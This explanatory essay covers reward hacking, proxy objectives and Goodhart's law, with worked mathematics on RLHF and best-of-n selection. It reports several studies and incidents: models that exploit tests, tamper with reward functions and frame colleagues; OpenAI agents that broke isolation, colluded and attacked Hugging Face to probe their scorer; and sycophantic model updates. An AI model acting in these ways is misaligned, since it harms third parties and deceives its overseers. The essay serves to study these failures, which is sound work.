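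These replies show that selecting a system for high reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward, but not that it is unlikely to. The goal of getting reward also fits the training data perfectly, so whether the system learns that goal or an alternative depends on inductive bias.

Turner also points out that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't apply to realistic systems, which can't try every action. An agent that never presses the button gets no update towards pressing it, like the policy in the previous section that never tried the shortcut. But this protection ends once the agent tries the action, since even a shortcut that a policy rarely takes can come to dominate its behaviour.

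The argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. The robot began training with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has already learned about rewards, graders and test scores from its pretraining text. Its first attempts at a task can therefore include reasoning such as "this should pass the check", which training strengthens when a high score follows. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed the effect of pretraining. By December 2025 he considered the pursuit of reward more likely than he had before, partly because of this effect.

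The 2022 essay acknowledges that training on many different tasks may have a similar effect. A habit specific to one task gains strength only from that task, while a general habit of working out what the grader wants can gain strength from all of them. If each reward strengthened both habits equally, one reward in each of 100 tasks would leave the general habit 100 times as strong as any specific one.

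### Systems that learn to track reward

Some systems pursue predicted reward by design. A model-based system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action with the best predicted outcome, as a chess program does when it searches through moves. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which have no built-in component for choosing actions this way.

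Critics reply that a model-free method can still produce a policy that tracks reward. In the two-lever example, the policy could be a network with a memory that sees the result of each pull, trained with a 1% chance before each pull that someone swaps the levers. A failure is then evidence of a swap, because the worse lever fails four times as often as the better one. If the odds against a swap start at 99 to 1, three failures in a row reduce them to 99 to 64, and a fourth makes a swap more likely than not. The policy with the highest expected return therefore changes levers after four failures in a row, with no change to its weights. Ordinary policy gradient training can find such a policy, although the training method itself does not plan ahead or predict rewards.

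This policy represents payouts and chooses actions according to them. Strictly, it follows the record of payouts in its input, so it would follow a false record even if the real payouts fell. The example also requires that information about reward reaches the policy and that the best action changes often enough during training to make that information useful. Language models don't usually see their numerical reward, but a model that works on a program for hours sees test results and error messages, which can serve the same purpose.

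A system may also pursue a goal of its own that isn't reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the base optimiser, the learning algorithm that searches through possible parameters, from a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches through possible plans. They stress that a system whose behaviour maximises some objective isn't necessarily an optimiser. For example, the lever policy with a single number maximises payouts without searching for anything.

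If training does produce a mesa-optimiser, it compares plans by its own standard, which only has to agree with the reward well enough during training. For example, a maze agent rewarded in training for reaching cheese in the upper right corner could learn to plan excellent routes to the corner rather than to the cheese. Skilled planning therefore doesn't prove that a system is planning to get reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the term inner alignment for the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective. Making the training objective match the intended one is a separate problem. Their argument doesn't show how often training produces such planners.

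### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective while failing the intended one. A common example is a coding model that makes the supplied tests pass without solving the problem. Many people took such cases as evidence that Turner was wrong.

Turner answered in December 2025 that the critics were using "reward" in a different sense. A model that games the tests has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, which it can do without seeking the reward signal. His essay was about systems that seek that signal for its own sake, for example by searching for whatever input makes their reward model give the highest score.

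The distinction is sound, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar one. A model can exploit a weakness in its tests through a narrow habit, without reasoning about how it will be graded, and a model that does reason about grading may behave well because it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. Turner's answer is less reassuring about safety, though. A model that aims at whatever counts as passing is closer to pursuing its score than to pursuing what the designers wanted, even if it would never interfere with the reward signal.

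### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

When a model's beliefs about the grader change, a model acting from habit should keep behaving as before, whereas one that acts for the sake of its score should switch to whatever it now believes will score well.

Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to measure what they call reward-seeking. They changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers. In one version, the documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents that implied the reverse. The grader gap is then

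share of comprehensions when the grader favours them − share when the grader opposes them

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The two authorities need to disagree, since a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it believes users like them too.

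The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed small. Training had therefore increased the model's sensitivity to graders in particular.

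The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or task completion affected its honesty much more in the later version than in the earlier one.

To check the method, they tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

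This is the most direct evidence so far for both representation and pursuit, because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. The evidence is limited, however, because the beliefs came from artificial documents and the o3 versions had not received the safety training that normally precedes release. The definition also covers a model that satisfies its grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so one can't tell from a large gap what the model ultimately aims at.

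### From exploited tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a model that learned to exploit coding rewards could also misbehave on unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the experiment and repeat it at the UK AI Security Institute with publicly available models and software.

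They trained four models on programming problems whose tests had three deliberate weaknesses. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 invented documents before reinforcement learning began. Two Olmo models then learned to exploit the tests, while two gpt-oss models did not. The table shows the Olmo results, with two runs of each model that differed only in random seed.

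| Model | Overall misalignment score | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the weaknesses removed, to see whether exploiting the rewards had caused the increase. Compared with these models, the increase was statistically significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B comparison model had also become more misaligned. In two models, the invented documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. The replication therefore supports a link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour in some models, but does not show that the link is dependable.

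Neither experiment shows that the models were pursuing reward when they misbehaved more widely. Framing a colleague had never earned a reward in the coding tasks. If anything, the result counts against the idea that such a model pursues only a high score, and suggests that training on dishonest solutions also changed its general conduct. If so, presenting the same solutions in a different context during training might produce different conduct.

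### When the prompt asks for the behaviour

Inoculation prompting tests this possibility. Researchers fine-tune a model on data that includes an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then test the model without that instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A GPT-4.1 model trained on these answers used both Spanish and capitals on other questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

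Further experiments used data known to cause emergent misalignment, including examples of insecure code and of reward hacking. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misbehaviour on other questions. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To see how this could work, suppose the log-odds of a Spanish answer is the sum of a general tendency and an extra amount that applies only when the prompt asks for Spanish. The probability of Spanish starts at 1% by default and 99% with the prompt. With log loss, each training step on a Spanish answer raises the general tendency in proportion to one minus the probability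 the model gave to Spanish. Ten steps of size 1 on Spanish answers without the prompt raise the default probability from 1% to about 83%. Ten steps on the same answers with the prompt raise it only to about 1.1%.

Other results fit this account. For insecure code, an instruction that described the fault worked, but a similar one that left the fault out did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives a possible reason why some prompts fail to inoculate. It reports that prompts asking for misaligned behaviour often did not produce it, perhaps because the models refused, and cites earlier evidence that prompts which produce more of a behaviour inoculate better against it.

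But the account is incomplete, because the unwanted tendency remained under some prompts. The inoculated models still misbehaved broadly when told "You write insecure code", an instruction that did not ask for broad misbehaviour and had not appeared in training.

The answers in the training data were the same with and without the instruction, so the behaviour that training strengthens doesn't by itself determine what a model learns. This counts against any simple theory in which a system comes to pursue whatever its objective favours, but the evidence is indirect because Tan and colleagues trained on fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning. In the replication by Golechha and colleagues, which did use reinforcement learning, a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment. That appears to conflict with Anthropic's results, but the rates were low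 and the error bars were wide.

### Training on flawed tasks at a larger scale

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a follow-up with a much more capable model. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that an earlier model had exploited or a reviewer had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulated situations, with another language model imitating the results of its actions.

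Anthropic reports that the trained model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. It attacked simulated systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. Anthropic also says that such problems have causes other than cheating during training, and that it found evidence that training aimed at good conduct can substantially reduce them.

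Willingness to tamper with the reward function comes closer to Turner's definition than gaming a test does. But the summary gives no rate and leaves open whether the model would choose reward over a completed task if it could have only one. Anthropic describes the harmful actions as serving "task success". Flawed tasks were also deliberately concentrated in the 80 environments, so the result shows what such training can do, not what ordinary training usually does.

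Anthropic reports a milder case from its normal training. In February 2026, a model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This suggests that the model had come to represent a grader even when the task didn't describe one. It is weaker evidence that the model was pursuing reward, because a habit of writing such notes would look the same. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

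### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to find the answers.

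The agents clearly represented the scorer, since they discussed it at length, but they were partly wrong about it. They expected it to check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their effort into dealing with this supposed check. This behaviour could hardly be a habit that the scorer had rewarded, and it fits pursuit of a score much better.

However, the agents' pursuit of their own scores doesn't explain all of their behaviour. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the group. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help other agents, although some of the agents that took these risks already had little chance of success. It is also unclear whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake or had learned to treat getting one as what it means to finish a task.

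Some evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning, which can mislead. Anthropic had to correct itself after Claude models gained access to real systems in separate cybersecurity evaluations. It first said that the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation, because they repeatedly wrote that they were. Researchers later edited the evidence the models saw and restarted them from points within the original records. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

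## Labels, tests and ratings as substitutes for what people want

Designers rarely train a system on the intended objective, because they can rarely measure it. A hospital wants to know which patients extra care would help most, but it can't observe how each patient would fare both with and without it. A company wants its chatbot's advice to work out well for users, but the results may take years to appear. Training requires a number for every example, so designers choose a measure they can collect quickly and cheaply.

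### Wiener's warning and Russell's criticism

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It couldn't learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could follow a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

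Wiener's milder example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally, and concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

He limited this warning to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. An owner who checks the warehouse every week can step in before a badly chosen target does too much damage.

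Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a broader criticism in *If We Succeed* (2022). He says that AI has followed a "standard model" since it began, in which designers build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. He grants that the model has been increasingly successful, but expects it to become untenable in real-world use because designers can't specify objectives completely and correctly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contrasts the real world with a simulated chessboard. The rules of chess define winning, so a chess program's designers don't have to specify the objective themselves.

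The criticism is that a fixed objective doesn't guarantee good results. Many substitutes still work well, and how far a particular one departs from what people want has to be measured.

### Health-care costs as a label for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, with access to its inputs, scores and the label it predicted. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

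The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, spending in the next year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

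The difference came from using cost as the label, because patients who get less care cost less, however ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to transport, competing demands from work and childcare, doctors' treatment of Black patients, and distrust of the health system.

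A perfect predictor of cost would therefore have the same fault, and better data could make the fault worse. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives an hour from the clinic and goes less often. Adding travel time to the inputs would make the cost predictions more accurate and move that patient further down the list.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on the programme with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on patients not used in training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

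| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, with the same inputs and training method. The change was smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them.

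Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

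The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most and assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The study shows that the choice of label affects who gets help, but it doesn't test whether the newly chosen patients would gain more from the programme.

### Rewards written by hand

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often write a reward themselves or borrow an existing score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The company assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught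 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to reward shaping that changed the best policy. Extra rewards based on potentials would have cancelled out as the boat circled, as they did for the robot in the corridor, but the boat gained points from three targets on each loop in the lagoon. In OpenAI's account, though, the targets were the only source of points, with no separate reward for finishing. If those points had cancelled out, every policy would have had the same return, so the designers would still have needed to reward finishing.

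A reward can also fail because of what it omits. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and removed the penalty on twisting its waist. The robot then held its waist at the 45° limit on every step, because no term in the reward opposed the twist and even a tiny advantage was enough to push it that far. The problem did not show in the recorded statistics, which were better than those of a corrected version. Average reward was 27.4 rather than 25.7, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases rather than 5.3%.

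The exact formula matters too. When told to stand still, an earlier version of the robot crept forward. Its reward for keeping still was e^(−v²/0.25), where v is its speed in metres per second. This formula is almost flat near zero, giving 1 for standing still, 0.99 at 0.05 metres per second and 0.85 at 0.2. A slight gain in balance from stepping forward therefore outweighed the lost reward. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, which grows steadily from zero, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

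### Gates and measurements in a robot's training

Numbers other than the reward also shape a policy. Engineers often use a curriculum, which makes tasks harder as the policy improves, with a gate that determines when to move on to harder tasks. The gate changes the objective because it changes the situations in which the policy earns its score.

Bora wanted the robot to lift one leg. A gate made the movement larger whenever the average error in the robot's joint angles was below about 14°. The hip of the leg it was supposed to lift missed its target by 59°, but only during about 30% of the movement, and the gate averaged the error over ten joints. The miss therefore added only 59° × 0.3/10, or about 1.8°, to the average. The gate opened at all seven checks while the robot kept both feet on the ground, so its results gave no information about whether the robot could lift a leg.

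Restarting training changed the objective in a similar way, although nobody had changed the reward. The saved files held the network but not the curriculum level, so a policy that had reached target speeds of 1.7 metres per second resumed training at 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 rounds.

One of Bora's tests was misleading for a different reason. It started many robots at the same moment and pushed them all after the same delay, which caught them at the same point in their stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50%. Testing more robots this way would have made these figures more precise without correcting the error. When Bora randomised the timing and pooled the results from four directions, the weaker push knocked over 3% of walking robots and the stronger one 47%.

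As Bora notes, that error involved no optimisation. A faulty measurement acts as an objective once someone uses it to choose between policies or designs. One independent researcher ran the study on one simulated robot with one random seed, so it can't show how common these faults are. But any gate of that form can average away a large error.

### Tests that reject correct work

Programmers have long used tests as a substitute for knowing whether code works, and developers now use the same tests as rewards when training models. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts training against a learned judge of human taste with training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Flattery doesn't affect a program's result, but the program checks only what its author wrote down.

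SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model's solution to a problem counts as correct if it passes that problem's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of these, which is 82 problems, or about one in six of the whole set. The true number could be higher, but the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, which models solved more often. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

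The two faults can reinforce each other. Suppose a test requires the exact wording of the original programmer's error message, which the problem description doesn't mention. A model that writes a correct solution from the description might match the wording one time in five and so score 0.2 on average, while a model that remembers the original solution would score 1. If a developer used this test as a reward, training would favour memory over programming skill. The tests in the reward-hacking experiments described earlier had the opposite fault of accepting programs that didn't solve the problem.

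Passing a test also doesn't always show that the model did the task. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

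A simplified example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It completes 40 as intended, passes 30 by exploiting the scoring program and fails 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Is the horizon above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | 70% | Yes |
| Left out | 57% | Yes |
| Counts as failure | 40% | No |

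All three answers come from the same attempts. Choosing between them depends on whether the task was to get a result accepted or to do the work, and the scoring program's output doesn't show which.

### From comparisons to a reward model

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or advice is kind, so developers ask people. One rater's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8, so developers usually show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model turns these choices into scores.

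Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is its score r plus a random error, and the rater picks the answer with the better impression. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, then

probability that A beats B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Applying the log loss to the rater's choice gives the training loss for one comparison:

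loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

Here x is the prompt. The difference between the scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers A, so the calculation is the same as for the coin in the first section. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the average loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847.

The reward model is a neural network trained on a finite set of comparisons, so it can learn shortcuts like any other network. It also has to score many answers that no person has rated.

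### The penalty for moving away from the reference model

Developers then train the language model, or policy, to produce answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ), for answers y drawn from π

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, so it penalises the policy for answers the reference model would rarely write.

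The best possible policy has a simple formula. Let

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π\*(·|x) )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

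Suppose the reference model gives a flattering reply 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the flattering reply. The flattering reply's score is then 0.847 higher, and the best policy depends on β.

| β | Probability of the flattering reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always follows a preference that 30% of raters reject. This happens even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, because the objective favours high scores rather than answers in proportion to people's preferences. The next section covers cases where the score keeps rising while quality falls.

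### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons don't show whether either answer is good. Adding 10 to every answer's score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't matter for the training objective above, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in π\*. But it means that a high score doesn't show that an answer is safe or correct.

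Comparisons also don't record how much better the preferred answer is. The gap between the two answers' scores measures how consistently people choose one of them, and only indirectly how much the choice matters. If every rater notices a trivial improvement in layout, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets. If only 70% notice a dangerous error in a dosage, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.847.

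Raters can also judge only what they can see. A rater who doesn't know whether a claim is true has to judge it by its tone, its level of detail and how well it fits what they already believe.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one score and that disagreement between raters is noise, but people can disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's circumstances.

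One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10. Including it then gives an average benefit of 1.2 units per user. But raters prefer the answer without it by four to one, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

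Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward models combine such raters by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average success against the others. The slope of the loss shows why. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the slope with respect to A's score is proportional to the sum, over every other answer B, of

σ(r_A − r_B) − (share of raters who prefer A to B)

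At the minimum this sum is zero, so A's average predicted success equals its average actual success. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted success against every opponent, so the scores rank the answers by average actual success.

This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 51% of raters rank three replies A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Success against the other two | Average |
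|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The model is fitted correctly in both cases. B could be considered better because nobody ranks it last, and A because it has a bare majority. As with average and worst-group loss, choosing between them means choosing an optimality criterion. Here the loss determines that criterion, even if the developers never consider it.

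### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five leading assistants of the time, across four kinds of writing task. In a set of human comparisons used for training, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. The assistants in the study are long out of date. Human ratings were probably not the only cause of their sycophancy, since some was present before reinforcement learning began.

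The same problem appeared on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

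The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. It fits what Sharma and colleagues found in human comparisons, but OpenAI did not publish a controlled experiment separating the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

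Users were still reporting sycophancy in 2026. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, with 328 (9.1%) under sycophancy, 217 (6.0%) under reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) under tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the figures can't show how often models behave this way without a count of the conversations that caused no complaint. They may also understate sycophancy relative to other faults, because users who enjoy an undeserved compliment are probably less likely to report it than users whose files disappear.

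## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder

A proxy can agree well with the intended objective in ordinary cases but be unreliable in the cases that score highest. Sicker patients cost more on average, and people tend to prefer better answers. But an optimiser selects whatever scores highest, and a high score can come from an error in the proxy as well as from real quality.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual modern wording of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Both versions leave open how quickly the measure fails and whether pursuing it does harm or only stops helping.

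### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the causes of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise.

- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will do better than by picking at random, but it will miss some of the best players.
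- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so outside it. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may go on favouring length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report seeing trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.
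- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, yet padding an answer adds no information.
- Adversarial: an agent with aims of its own manipulates the proxy. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests that are meant to check its work.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the true value of an answer follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is this true value plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

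The highest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.5 on average. The proxy score is the sum of true value and error, each with a variance of 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest proxy score among 100 answers is therefore about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5, on average. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of that score on average. The chosen answer therefore has a true value of about 1.8, whereas choosing by true value would have given 2.5.

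| Number of answers | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Its true value | True value if chosen by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The proxy overstates the true value by a growing amount, but the true value keeps rising, and selection by proxy always achieves 71% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for normal distributions. If the true value has variance s² and the error has variance t², the fraction of a score's excess over the average that reflects true value is s²/(s² + t²). If the error has three times the variance of the true value, that fraction is a quarter.

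*Embedded Agency* describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Halving every score in the example makes the scores accurate on average but doesn't change which answer wins. The discount can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 suggests a true value of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 suggests 2.0, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice.

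### Heavy-tailed errors

The result of optimising a proxy harder depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 10. With normal errors, a true value of 5 and an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10, because a normal distribution makes two large values far more likely than one value twice as large. Suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². Then a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 34,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 and an error of 5. The table gives the average true value of answers that pass a threshold on the proxy score.

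| Minimum proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection helps, but strict selection loses almost all of the gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. It also proves that the average true value rises without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit.

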